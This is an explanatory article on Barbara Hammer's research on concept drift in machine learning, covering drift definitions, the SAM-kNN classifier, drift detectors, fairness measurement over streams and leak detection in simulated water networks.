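# Barbara Hammer on learning and explanation under concept drift

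## Concept drift and the purpose of Barbara Hammer's research on it

Concept drift, or drift for short, is a change over time in the probability distribution that generates a system's data. It matters in machine learning because a model learns from past data but has to work on data generated after its training ended. For example, a factory might train a model to sort good parts from faulty ones using sensor readings. The engineers test the model on parts held back from training, find that it sorts nearly all of them correctly, and install it. A year later, the sensor has aged and reads slightly high, or customers have begun to order parts of a different size, and the model makes new mistakes even though nobody has changed it.

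The test at launch correctly measured how well the model sorts parts from the same source as the training data, but the result carries over to later parts only if that source stays the same. Classical machine learning assumes that it does, treating the examples at training, at testing and in use as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, name seasons, the changed demands of individual customers and the ageing of sensors among the things that break this assumption. A larger test set would not have helped the factory, since it would only have given a more precise estimate for the period before launch. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, note that operators often have to keep retraining a deployed model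 as the process behind its data changes.

Barbara Hammer leads the machine learning group at CITEC, Bielefeld University's research institute for cognitive interaction technology. She is also a fellow of the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for AI research, which lists trustworthy AI and lifelong machine learning among her specialities. She has written most of her recent work on drift with Valerie Vaquet and Fabian Hinder. Hinder has a master's degree in pure mathematics and, according to Bielefeld University, began his doctoral research there in 2019. Johannes Brinkrolf and André Artelt co-wrote several of the papers.

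Several projects fund the research. The most relevant to drift is Water-Futures, a European Research Council project on urban drinking water that runs from 2021 to 2027 and includes the group's studies of leaks. In *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both Water-Futures and the KI-Akademie OWL, a regional AI academy with federal funding until 2028. Bielefeld University's *Current Research Projects* also lists a project on explaining change to users, which the German Research Foundation funded from 2021 to 2025, and an earlier one with the Honda Research Institute on learning from drifting data streams. Hammer also coordinated SAIL, a project on the whole life cycle of AI systems.

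### What changes, and how fast

Let X be the input, here the sensor's readings, and Y the label, good or faulty. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), or which inputs occur, while real drift is a change in P(Y | X), or how the label depends on the input. If the factory starts to make more small parts and judges them by the old standard, the drift is virtual. If a customer demands tighter tolerances, a part that passed last month fails today with the same readings, and the drift is real. The ageing sensor produces both kinds at once, because new readings occur and a given reading now comes from a different sort of part.

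Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) use these definitions in their survey of the field, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. "Virtual drift" has had other meanings, though. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), which Hammer co-authored, traces how the term's meaning shifted from a change in P(X) that forces a model update to a change that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. It then proposes a narrower meaning, in which the inputs move into new regions while every earlier example keeps its label.

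Virtual drift can hurt a model even though the correct labels have not changed. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two forms. In zoom-in drift, the data concentrate in a region that was sparse during training, where the model learned only a rough boundary between the classes. In expansionary drift, the data move into a region that was absent from training. In both cases the model needs new examples, but what it learned before remains true. After real drift, some of the old knowledge is false, and a model that retains it will keep making errors.

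The right response can therefore differ from one part of the data to another. Gower-Winter and Krempl illustrate this with a stream that has one input variable and changes once. In two regions of the input nothing changes, so the model can stay as it is. A third region is new, and the model only has to learn it. In the fourth, the new labels contradict the old ones, so the model must discard its old examples before it learns from new ones. In practice, it is not always possible to tell these cases apart. *What Changed?* (2026), a study of how to diagnose real and virtual drift, describes a procedure that kept recomputing its confidence intervals on borderline cases. It settled on a diagnosis in 63% of runs, and those runs split almost evenly between the two possible responses.

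Drift also differs in its course over time. It is abrupt when the distribution changes at one moment, as when a technician swaps the sensor overnight. In gradual drift the old and the new distribution overlap for a while: the factory draws on two suppliers, say, and the share of the new one rises from week to week. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, like the slow ageing of the sensor. Drift is recurring when an earlier distribution comes back, and here Gower-Winter and Krempl give the example of public transport, which people use differently on weekdays and at weekends. (A reader who turns to the journal version of the survey, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, will find the descriptions of gradual and incremental drift the other way round. The usage here is that of the 2023 version and of Cossu and colleagues.)

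### Keeping a model accurate, and monitoring a system

When a data stream (data that arrive one after another over time) drifts, someone may want to keep a model accurate, which is called model adaptation. They may instead want to know that the system has changed, and how, so that a person or another program can act, which is called monitoring. In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues treat these as separate goals, and much of the group's work depends on this distinction.

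Suppose, for example, that a cutting tool in the factory wears down and the parts come out slightly different. An engineer who cares only about the sorting model will update it. If the update succeeds, the error falls back to its old level, but the worn tool is still in the machine. Someone who monitors the production line cares about the change in the data because it is a sign of that wear. The survey likewise distinguishes causes of drift that call for different responses. A change in the observed process may point to a malfunction, a change in a sensor calls for a replacement, and a change in the environment may call for an adapted model.

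Adaptation and monitoring also call for different evidence. For adaptation, the natural signal is the model's own error, often the test-then-train error, measured by testing the model on each new example before training on it. Loss-based detectors track this error, and a rise means it is time to update the model. But the error responds only to changes that affect the model's task, and the data can change a good deal without affecting the boundary the model has learned. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's error and real drift "rather vague", because it depends heavily on the type of model and the set-up. For monitoring, they therefore prefer distribution-based detectors, which look for drift in the data themselves. These detectors also need no labels, though nobody can observe real drift without labels.

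Monitoring raises the questions of whether and when drift has occurred, how large it is, and which data it affects. For some faults, even full answers are of little use. In the survey's example, a degrading sensor alters every record from some point on, so a list of affected records would include every record after that point. The operator needs a description of what happened. In other cases, only the correlation between several variables has changed, which a person could hardly notice without help from a machine because no single variable looks unusual. The practical reason for this work, according to Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) in the second part of the journal version, is that machine learning systems now supervise industrial processes, often fail to generalise when the environment changes or a sensor degrades, and can then malfunction in ways that endanger safety.

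### Drift as dependence between data and time

The obvious definition of drift, that two records in a sample come from different distributions, has the awkward consequence of making drift a property of the sampling rather than of the process. For example, suppose an outdoor sensor's readings vary with the hour of the day. If one technician reads it every hour and another only at noon, the first sample contains drift and the second may contain none, although both come from the same sensor over the same weeks.

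Hinder, Artelt and Hammer removed the difficulty in 2019 by making time itself a random variable. In their model, a time T is drawn from a distribution that describes when observations arrive, and a record X is then drawn from the distribution that holds at that time. Drift exists if two independently drawn times have a positive probability of having different data distributions. A deviation so brief that nobody would ever observe a record from it does not count.

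From this follows the result on which most of the group's later methods rest: there is drift exactly when data and time are statistically dependent. Independence means that for every set A of possible records and every stretch of time W,

P(T in W and X in A) = P(T in W) × P(X in A).

The reasoning is short in both directions. If the distribution is the same at all times, then knowing the time tells one nothing about the record, and the equation holds. If the equation holds for all A and W, then the distribution of the records given the time is the overall distribution at practically every time, so nothing has drifted. (The 2019 paper attaches some technical conditions, which ordinary numerical data meet.)

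In a small numerical example of the dependence, each record has the value A, B or C, and half of the records come from before a change and half from after it.

| Value | Probability before | Probability after | Share of all records | Probability of "after" and this value | The same if data and time were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
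| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The value C makes up 0.35 of all records, the average of 0.2 and 0.5. If data and time were independent, a record would be both "after" and C with probability 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so data and time are dependent and there is drift. One can also use the table to guess the time from the value. A record with the value C comes from after the change with probability 0.25 / 0.35, or about 0.71, while for B the probability is 0.2. For A it is 0.5, so the value A gives no information about when a record arose.

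Analysts can therefore check for drift by testing whether the data are independent of time, and statisticians already had efficient methods for such tests. These tests also don't require the analyst to choose two time windows to compare. Hinder and colleagues give the example of a value whose average rises and falls like a sine wave. Two windows that each span a whole number of periods have the same overall distribution, so comparing them reveals no drift, although the value depends on time throughout. The same paper proves that whenever there is drift along a time line, the data before some moment differ in distribution from the data after it. Comparing two windows can therefore detect such drift in principle, provided that the analyst divides the data at a suitable moment.

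In these terms, real drift means that the label Y still depends on the time T once the input X is known. The factory's tighter tolerances are an example, since one now needs the date as well as the reading to tell whether a part passes.

The definition concerns probabilities, but an analyst has only a finite number of records. With 20 records, the expected number that are both "after" and C is five, against 3.5 under independence, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 records, the expected numbers are 500 and 350. The model also requires the observations to be independent of one another. A stream of ballots meets this requirement, as Hinder and colleagues note in the journal version, whereas successive temperatures of a single object form a time series and need separate treatment. Finally, dependence between data and time shows that something changed, but doesn't show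 whether the change is harmful.

### Hammer's case for the whole life of an AI system

In public, Hammer has made a broader argument, based on examples rather than theorems. When SAIL (Sustainable Life-cycle of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems) began in August 2022, Paderborn University's *Making artificial intelligence sustainable* quoted her as saying that "new situations continually arise" in operation and cause problems for the AI. Four universities in eastern North Rhine-Westphalia took part, and the state government provided up to 14.8 million euros.

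She gave the fullest version after the launch, when Metzen interviewed her about the network in *Smart systems must become sustainable and safe*. Hammer said that research and development had concentrated on technical problems during a system's introduction and had paid less attention to how it works with people over the years. Their needs often become clear only once the product is on the market. Her example was a care bed that patients operate by voice. Speech recognition works less well for people with Alzheimer's disease, so the bed often fails to respond to them. On industry, she asked how a system could adapt when a company wants to customise its products more, which leaves its models with less data that also change.

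The industrial question is close to the subject of the drift papers. The care bed fits less well, because it can fail without any change in how people speak, when the people who lie in it differ from those on whom the developers tested it. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues use a wide definition of drift that includes differences between the source of the training data and the place of use, and this definition covers the bed. Hammer did not call it drift in the interview, and she gave no failure rates.

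Her statements from 2025 and 2026 are further removed from the technical work. In September 2025, SAIL produced an article with more than 20 authors on how humans and machines generalise. When it was published, she told Nienhaus (2025), in *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*, that before AI enters medicine, transport or decision-making "we must understand how these systems handle the unknown". In 2026, as the SAIL network was ending, she said in Paderborn University's *SAIL demonstrates that AI can be sustainable and responsible* that sustainable thinking is "a matter of social responsibility" and that AI should help to solve society's problems and not make them worse.

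SAIL held its closing conference in Bielefeld on May 7, 2026, and its funding ran until July. According to the Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *Research in Focus*, the project involved around 80 researchers and produced more than 270 publications. The results include methods for finding mislabelled blood samples and research on using sensors to monitor patients in a smart care bed. The universities continue to work together in the KI-Akademie OWL and in a new regional unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, with Hammer as one of the unit's co-directors, according to idw's *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026). The two closing accounts, from Paderborn and the Heinz Nixdorf Institute, don't include a figure for how long any system kept working once it was in use.

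## Updating a model while the data change

To keep a model accurate on a data stream, a program usually predicts each record's label with the current model, measures the error once the true label arrives, and adjusts the model slightly using that record. If a change in the errors triggers a drift detector, the program also resets the model or trains a new one on the records that follow. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) describe this as the typical stream-learning loop in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*.

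The test-then-train error is the share of predictions that are wrong. The loop works only if someone supplies the true labels promptly, so in the factory an inspector would have to measure every part.

Adjusting a model slightly after every record is called passive adaptation, and resetting it after an alarm is called active adaptation. Losing, Hammer and Wersing describe the weaknesses of both in *KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift* (2016). A passive method does not look for drift, so it cannot miss it or raise a false alarm. But it adapts at a roughly constant speed, so it makes many mistakes after an abrupt change. An active method reacts quickly to an abrupt change but may miss incremental drift, which can be too weak at any one moment to set off the alarm. After an alarm, an active method usually discards everything the model has learned, including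 what is still true.

### A classifier with a short-term and a long-term memory

Losing and Wersing, of the Honda Research Institute Europe, worked with Hammer on SAM-kNN, a self-adjusting memory classifier that does not require the user to know in advance which type of drift will occur. It builds on the k-nearest-neighbour method, which stores labelled examples and labels a new record by a vote among the k closest ones. In their experiments, k is 5 and closer neighbours count for more. The method suits drifting data because deleting a stored example removes its influence at once.

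SAM-kNN stores examples in two memories. The short-term memory is a window of the most recent examples and should represent only the current distribution. The long-term memory holds older information that does not contradict the short-term memory. Together they hold at most 5,000 examples.

After each new example, the program checks whether a shorter window would have done better. Suppose the short-term memory holds 800 examples. The program computes the test-then-train error over the last 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 examples, starting each time with an empty model, and keeps the window with the lowest error. If a customer tightened the tolerances 120 parts ago, the three longest windows mix parts judged by the old and new tolerances, and the last 100 examples will probably give the lowest error. The program therefore adapts its window without a separate drift detector, but with some delay,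 since it needs enough new examples to outweigh the old ones. Losing and colleagues found that the delay shrinks as the drift gets stronger.

Next, the program removes old examples that contradict the new one. Say a part with a reading of 10.0 turns out to be faulty. The program looks up its five nearest neighbours in the short-term memory. Three of them are also faulty, and the farthest of these three has a reading of 10.4, which sets a radius of 0.4. The program then looks up the five nearest neighbours in the long-term memory and deletes any that lie within this radius and have the label "good". When the short-term memory shrinks, the program checks the examples that drop out in the same way against all those that remain there, and moves the ones it doesn't delete into the long-term memory.

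When space runs out, the program compresses the long-term memory. For each class, it groups the old examples into half as many clusters as there are examples and keeps only the centre of each cluster. Repeated compression makes the record of past data coarser, but the program never discards an example merely because it is old.

To make a prediction, the program uses the short-term memory, the long-term memory or both combined, whichever has been most accurate over the period the short-term memory covers. This helps with one artificial test stream, which reveals a chessboard square by square and, after every four squares, draws examples from the whole board. The program relies on its short-term memory while single squares appear, but makes heavy use of the long-term memory when the whole board returns, because that memory still contains the earlier squares.

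### Results in 2016 and in later comparisons

Losing and colleagues tested SAM-kNN and five other methods on seven artificial and six real streams. They had created six of these 13 streams, including Outdoor, in which a mobile robot approaches 40 objects in a garden, and Rialto, which records the colours of ten buildings beside the Rialto bridge in Venice over 20 days of changing light. The table gives the test-then-train error in per cent for SAM-kNN, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed window of 5,000 examples, and Leveraging Bagging. Leveraging Bagging, which combines a group of decision trees with drift detectors, had the second-lowest average error.

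| Stream | SAM-kNN | Fixed window | Leveraging Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Squares (incremental real drift) | 2.30 | 68.87 | 12.17 |
| Transient Chessboard (recurring virtual drift) | 6.25 | 7.36 | 17.95 |
| Mixed Drift (several types at once) | 13.33 | 31.00 | 26.29 |
| Electricity | 17.52 | 28.61 | 16.78 |
| Outdoor | 11.25 | 13.98 | 39.97 |
| Rialto | 18.58 | 22.74 | 39.64 |
| Average of all 13 streams | 12.39 | 23.96 | 20.97 |

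SAM-kNN had the lowest average error by a clear margin, although it ranked first on only four of the 13 streams. Its strength was avoiding large errors. Its highest was about 22%, whereas each of the other methods exceeded 44% on at least one stream. Part of its lead came from the choice of window, however. With a limit of 1,000 examples instead of 5,000, the plain classifier's average error fell to 19.33%, and on the six real streams its error was within about 1.2 percentage points of SAM-kNN's.

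The Electricity result is weak evidence for any of these methods. The task is to predict whether the price of electricity is rising or falling, and *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) notes that repeating the previous label already scores well. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, put the accuracy of this rule at 84.8%. Its error of about 15% is lower than that of all six methods in 2016. On Rialto, the rule is never right, so it cannot explain SAM-kNN's success there.

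Later comparisons of SAM-kNN are mixed. *A Neighbor-Searching Discrepancy-based Drift Detection Scheme for Learning Evolving Data* (2024) ranks it fifth of 13 methods on five real streams, with a mean accuracy of 74.48% against 75.20% for the top method, although its two memories had room for only 70 examples. In *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift*, Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek (2026) found that deleting contradictory examples can do harm. They simulated a stream in which the common and the rare class swapped places twice. SAM-kNN's performance across the two classes fell faster than a plain nearest-neighbour classifier's, though the plain one also used 20 neighbours instead of five. SAM-kNN did very well in another test, where the difficulty came from examples in rarely visited regions.

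Deletion is also permanent, so if the factory's customer returns to the old tolerances, SAM-kNN has to relearn them. The decision tree that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose avoids this by storing old records and choosing which ones to ignore at each retraining. This requires more storage than stream learning traditionally allows, but where storage is available, ordinary batch learning often beats drift-aware methods. SAM-kNN's two-memory design has spread to other tasks. Hammer's group adapted it to predict numerical values in water networks, in *SAM-kNN Regressor for Online Learning in Water Distribution Networks* (2022).

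### When a rising error calls for retraining

SAM-kNN and most other adaptive methods rely on the test-then-train error, but a rise in this error does not always mean that the model is out of date. Suppose the factory's sensor readings fall into two regions. The best possible rule errs on 5% of parts in region A and on 25% in region B, where good and faulty parts give similar readings. If 20% of parts lie in B, the overall error is

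0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

Then B's share grows to 60%, and the error rises to

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%.

A detector that monitors the error may well raise an alarm, but the drift is virtual and a newly trained model could at best match the old rule.

The error can also stay the same when retraining would help. With the original shares, suppose the rule calls every part in B good, but a random quarter of them are faulty. The process then changes so that the faulty quarter is exactly the parts with the highest readings. The old rule still errs on 25% of B and 9% overall. A new rule could separate the faulty parts in B from the good ones perfectly and cut the overall error to 4%.

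Hinder and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, training on the new data yields a better model exactly when the old model's error has risen. The lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach must stay constant, and the training method must come arbitrarily close to it when given enough data. Both factory examples violate the first condition, since the lowest possible error rises from 9% to 17% in one and falls from 9% to 4% in the other. In practice nobody observes this lowest error directly, so an engineer who sees an error of 17% cannot tell from that number alone whether to retrain. A better detector would not solve this problem in general, because no detector of real drift works on every stream.

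The same problem can affect SAM-kNN's choice of window. If B's share falls from 60% to 20%, recent data are easier to classify than earlier data, and a shorter window may have a lower error even though the older examples are all still valid. The long-term memory limits the damage because it stores the discarded examples that do not contradict the remaining ones.

### Which models virtual drift can make outdated

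Whether old examples do harm also depends on the type of model. Hinder and colleagues define model drift, in the strong sense, as a change for which no single model of a given type performs close to the optimum both before and after. They show that virtual drift cannot cause this for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and radial basis function networks, a type of neural network. These models are flexible enough to approximate any rule, so one model can follow the true rule in both the old and the new regions, and the program can keep its old examples. For support vector machines and for linear regression with squared error, virtual drift can make it necessary to delete old examples.

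Their counterexample has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when both inputs have the same sign. In the first period, the first input is always negative, so the label is positive when the second input is negative. In the second period, the first input is always positive, so the label is positive when the second input is positive. The rule is the same throughout, but a linear model has to swap the positive and negative sides of its boundary between periods, and no single straight line separates the labels across both.

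The result is about the best model that each type allows, so a model trained on limited data may still need new examples after virtual drift. The proof of a stronger claim, that model drift occurs exactly when there is real drift, assumes two classes, squared error, a model that outputs probabilities, and a model type flexible enough to approximate any continuous function.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on eight synthetic and three real datasets. They shuffled the real data to remove unknown drift, then created real drift by switching labels and virtual drift by dividing the input space with a random decision tree. They trained eight types of model and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Both kinds of drift lowered every model's accuracy on every dataset, except that the results for two linear models under virtual drift were inconclusive on one dataset.

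They then trained the models on data from before and after the change together. The models remained less accurate with real drift than they would have been without drift, but virtual drift mostly made no clear difference. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers benefited most from the old data, while naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine did not benefit. This supports keeping old data for flexible models after virtual drift, if it is possible to tell which kind of drift has occurred.

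### When adaptation hides the drift

In these experiments the model stays fixed while the data change. Error is even harder to interpret when the model keeps learning, as Minato, Popineau and colleagues showed in *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026). They combined an adaptive random forest with a separate monitor. The forest is a group of decision trees that learns continuously and replaces trees when drift occurs. The monitor adds up excess errors and reports a change when the sum crosses a threshold. In one test, an abrupt change raised the error by 33 percentage points at first. With a high threshold, the monitor detected none of 100 such changes, because the forest recovered before enough errors had accumulated. When they prevented the forest from replacing trees, the monitor detected 49.

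Larger changes can be harder to detect in this way. With a lower threshold, the monitor missed 8% of the changes that raised the error by about 33 points but 96% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted faster to the larger changes. The problem is specific to monitors that accumulate errors. A monitor that compares the average error in different parts of a window missed fewer than 5% of strong changes, as long as it checked as often as the forest's own detectors. In the factory, a model can adapt to the worn cutting tool so well that the operator is never alerted to the fault.

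### Fast adaptation and the retention of old knowledge

The guide by Cossu and colleagues describes two research fields that approach changing data with contrasting aims. Streaming machine learning aims to adapt models quickly and tests them on current data. Continual learning, which mostly concerns neural networks, aims to retain what a model learned earlier and tests it on examples from all past tasks. Cossu and colleagues argue for combining the two fields as streaming continual learning.

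Cossu and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the stream with virtual drift, the models had to tell odd digits from even ones, and each stage introduced a new pair of digits. In the stream with real drift, all digits appeared throughout, but the task changed, for example from identifying even digits to identifying digits greater than four. After each stage, they tested the models on the current task and all earlier ones, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

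With virtual drift, a network trained with experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into the training, averaged 0.94. The same network without replay averaged 0.46, and an adaptive random forest averaged 0.40. With real drift, all the methods scored between 0.24 and 0.27. Replay also made it hard for the network to learn the new task, because the stored examples still had their old labels.

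The low scores under real drift are partly a result of the test. For a picture of a 7, the correct answer is "no" if the task is to say whether the digit is even and "yes" if the task is to say whether it is greater than four. A model that receives only the picture cannot give both answers. Replay also made the new task harder to learn, which is better evidence of a conflict between the two aims than the low scores are. In one respect the experiment was easier than a real stream, because the researchers told the networks when each stage began.

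SAM-kNN already separates recent from older knowledge. Unlike replay, it deletes old examples that contradict new ones. The guide proposes a similar division for larger systems, with a fast learner that adapts to current data and a slow one that keeps knowledge for later use. The experiment did not test such a system.

### Measuring fairness over a changing stream

An average over a whole stream can also hide unfair treatment by a model. Suppose a model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women in the first half of a stream, and the reverse in the second. With equal numbers of men and women in each half, it accepts 50% of each group overall. The cumulative difference is zero, although the gap was 20 percentage points at every moment.

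In *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning*, Lammers, Hinder and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the stream where the data change, calculating a fairness score for each segment and averaging the scores. They divided the stream using a detector that looks for changes in the labels and in the sensitive attribute, such as gender. Fixed-length windows would be simpler, but the result depended considerably on the windows' length and overlap.

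They tested this on two standard datasets, Adult and Student, after adding several changes at known points. They ran each experiment ten times. The table shows the difference in acceptance rates between the groups, in percentage points, over the whole stream, over the segments the detector found, and over the true segments.

| Stream | Whole stream | Detected segments | True segments |
|---|---|---|---|
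| Adult, Gender Switch | 3.12 | 28.42 | 28.43 |
| Adult, Debiasing | 0.19 | 3.49 | 3.53 |
| Student, Boy Support | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| Student, Adjust Grades | 0.74 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

In the Gender Switch stream, the usual cumulative score made the difference in acceptance rates look about nine times smaller than it was. Three other fairness measures showed the same pattern, but they varied so much between runs on this stream that the difference in acceptance rates is the strongest evidence. The detector found no change in the Boy Support stream, which had the weakest drift, so the new score was the same as the cumulative one and understated the difference by half. Lammers and colleagues have not yet examined subtle changes that develop over a longer time.

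## Detecting drift and finding the data it affects

A drift detector takes a sample from a data stream and determines whether the distribution changed while the sample was being collected. *The Window Dilemma* divides the typical procedure into four steps. The detector first chooses which records to compare, usually those in an older and a newer time window. It then summarises each window, for example as a histogram, although some methods skip this step. Next, it computes how much the two windows differ. Finally, it tests whether chance alone could explain the difference.

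In the factory, a program might compare last week's 500 sensor readings with this week's. To judge whether chance could explain the difference between the histograms, it can pool the 1,000 readings and split them at random into two groups of 500, many times over. If only one random split in 100 gives a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation and the program raises an alarm. But a program that ran this test every hour would average between one and two false alarms a week, even if nothing changed.

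A before/after classifier tests for drift by trying to predict which window a record came from. The program labels the older records "before" and the newer ones "after", trains a classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. If both windows have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing, except by luck. Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues proposed a detector of this kind, D3, in *Unsupervised concept drift detection with a discriminative classifier* (2019). In the earlier example with the values A, B and C, the best classifier predicts "before" for B and "after" for C, and guesses at random for A. It is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing alone. The choice of classifier limits which changes the program can find. For instance, a linear classifier misses the change if the readings spread out evenly around an unchanged average.

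Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*, present a detector that tests directly for dependence between data and time instead of dividing the data into two windows. The 2019 paper by Hinder and colleagues describes a forerunner, which keeps a single window and notes when each record arrived. After every new record, it tests whether data and time are dependent. If they are, it drops the oldest records until the dependence disappears or the window reaches a minimum size. Roughly, the test measures whether records that arrive close together are more alike than other pairs. Testing for dependence suits the slowly ageing sensor, because there is no obvious point at which to divide its data.

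### What a universal detector can and cannot find

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, call a detector universal if, given enough data, it raises correct alarms with high probability on every possible stream. As the sample grows, its worst false-alarm rate on streams without drift must eventually be lower than its alarm rate on any stream with drift. Hinder and colleagues note in the 2024 survey that 100 records may be enough for one stream, while 10,000 are too few for another because the change is so small. A universal detector can therefore still miss a change in a given sample.

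Universal detectors exist for drift in the data as a whole, with or without labels, because some independence tests limit false alarms and eventually find any dependence.

Real drift is harder to detect because it means the label depends on time even when the input is known. Testing for it requires comparing parts that have the same reading but come from different times. Continuous readings almost never match exactly, so in practice one compares parts with similar readings. Suppose parts that read about 10.0 passed last month and fail now. The customer may have tightened the tolerances, which is real drift. Or the outcome may always have depended on the sixth decimal place of the reading, and those digits have shifted, in which case the rule is unchanged and the drift is virtual. The second explanation is far-fetched, but no finite sample can rule out every explanation like it unless one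 assumes that similar readings lead to similar outcomes. Hinder and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that no useful test for this kind of conditional dependence exists without assumptions about the data.

They add their own theorem about loss-based detectors, which shows that real drift can leave both the best model and its error unchanged. Suppose there are 17 parts with two measurements each, and a model separates good parts from faulty ones with a straight line. There are 2^17, or 131,072, ways to label the parts, but a standard bound allows at most about 65,800 combinations of a line's predictions and a number of errors. At least two labellings must therefore share the same best line and the same number of errors. If the true labels change from one of these labellings to the other, the drift is of this kind. The same argument works for any type of classifier of limited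 complexity.

The limits disappear if one considers only certain kinds of stream. For example, a test for real drift is possible for normally distributed data. Hinder and colleagues recommend using a distribution-based detector on the labelled data to find moments when drift may have occurred, then checking each for real drift with a test that suits the data.

Their experiments show how much a loss-based detector can depend on the stream. Each of the 200 runs used a stream with one real drift, four virtual ones and seven stretches without drift. The loss-based detector KSWIN, combined with a single rule-based model, found the real drift in 84% of runs on electricity data but in only 1% on SEA, an artificial dataset. ShapeDD, a distribution-based detector from Hammer's group, found it in 72% of runs on the electricity data and 97% on SEA. It also raised alarms at many of the virtual drifts,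 which is correct for a detector meant to find any kind of drift. DDM, another loss-based detector, caught 96% of the real drifts on the electricity data, but it also raised alarms in more than five of the seven stretches without drift.

A distribution-based detector still has to monitor the right data. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they had inserted known changes. One detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when they abruptly reordered the input variables, but came close to last when they swapped class labels instead.

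### Leaks in a simulated water network

A leak in a water network changes the distribution of the pressure readings, so a drift detector should find it. Hydraulic methods compare the readings with a detailed simulation of the network. They tend to miss small leaks, and the simulation requires pipe diameters and live consumption data that water companies often lack. In *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024) tested whether pressure readings alone would be enough to detect leaks.

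The researchers used L-Town, a simulated network modelled on part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus. The part they studied has 661 nodes, 764 pipes and 29 pressure sensors, which give a reading every 15 minutes for 364 days. In each scenario, one leak of between 7 and 19 mm opens at some point and stays open, and they ran scenarios for every pipe. Simulation was necessary because nobody knows exactly when and where leaks begin in a real network.

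For loss-based detection, they trained models on two weeks without a leak, then compared the models' errors on data with and without a leak. Some models forecast a sensor's next reading, and their errors separated the two cases no better than chance for small leaks and only weakly for large ones. Other models estimated one sensor's reading from the other 28, and their errors separated the cases reasonably well for leaks of about 15 to 19 mm but barely better than chance for small ones.

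The models failed as detectors because they generalised too well, predicting the pressures almost as accurately with a small leak as without one. An analysis of a simple linear model suggests why this happened in the forecasting task. The model relied heavily on the reading just before the one it had to predict. Once a leak has lowered the pressure, that earlier reading is lower too, so the forecast probably stays close to the actual value.

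The distribution-based methods compared two consecutive weeks. When the boundary between the weeks coincided with the start of the leak, they did much better than the loss-based ones, and the before/after classifiers reliably found even 7 mm leaks. In practice the boundary will rarely fall at the right moment. When it fell four days too early, leaving only three days with the leak in the second week, most of the methods still gave reasonable results, except for the smallest leaks. A linear before/after classifier could detect the smallest leaks after five days, and gave usable scores for large leaks after one.

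The window length was crucial because water use follows daily, weekly and seasonal cycles. Vaquet and colleagues showed this for one leak with a curve that marks likely moments of change. With windows of one day, the curve marked the weekends. With windows slightly shorter than a week, it oscillated strongly. With windows of two weeks or more, the seasons had a larger effect than the leak. Windows of exactly one week all contain the same mix of days and nights, weekdays and weekends, and are short enough for the seasons to matter little. The researchers had also tried subtracting an average week from the readings, but this worked less well and requires past data without leaks.

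DAWIDD scored lower than the window-comparing methods for the same reason. It treats the two weeks as one block, and pressure within that block depends on time even without a leak, because it differs between day and night. In 2019, Hinder and colleagues had counted among the single-window method's advantages that it detects a regular cycle that two well-aligned windows miss, but an operator looking for leaks wants the method to ignore that cycle.

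These results are upper limits in one respect, because Vaquet and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated leaks from normal operation, and an operator would still have to choose an alarm threshold. They also chose the window length after studying the same simulated network.

### The objection that windows produce the drift

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue that this dependence on windows is a general problem. In their example, the average of a normally distributed value rises from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. If someone splits the data in the middle to compare the start with the end, the averages of the two windows differ by only about 5. Moving the split towards one end makes that end's window more representative but the other's less so. Finding the best split would require knowing the distributions, which are unknown. They conclude that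 an alarm shows at best that the chosen windows appear to differ.

They also object that alarms can rarely be checked, because real data do not come with a record of when drift occurred. Researchers often point instead to the improved accuracy of a model that retrains after each alarm. But frequent retraining can improve accuracy on its own, since successive data points in many streams are similar.

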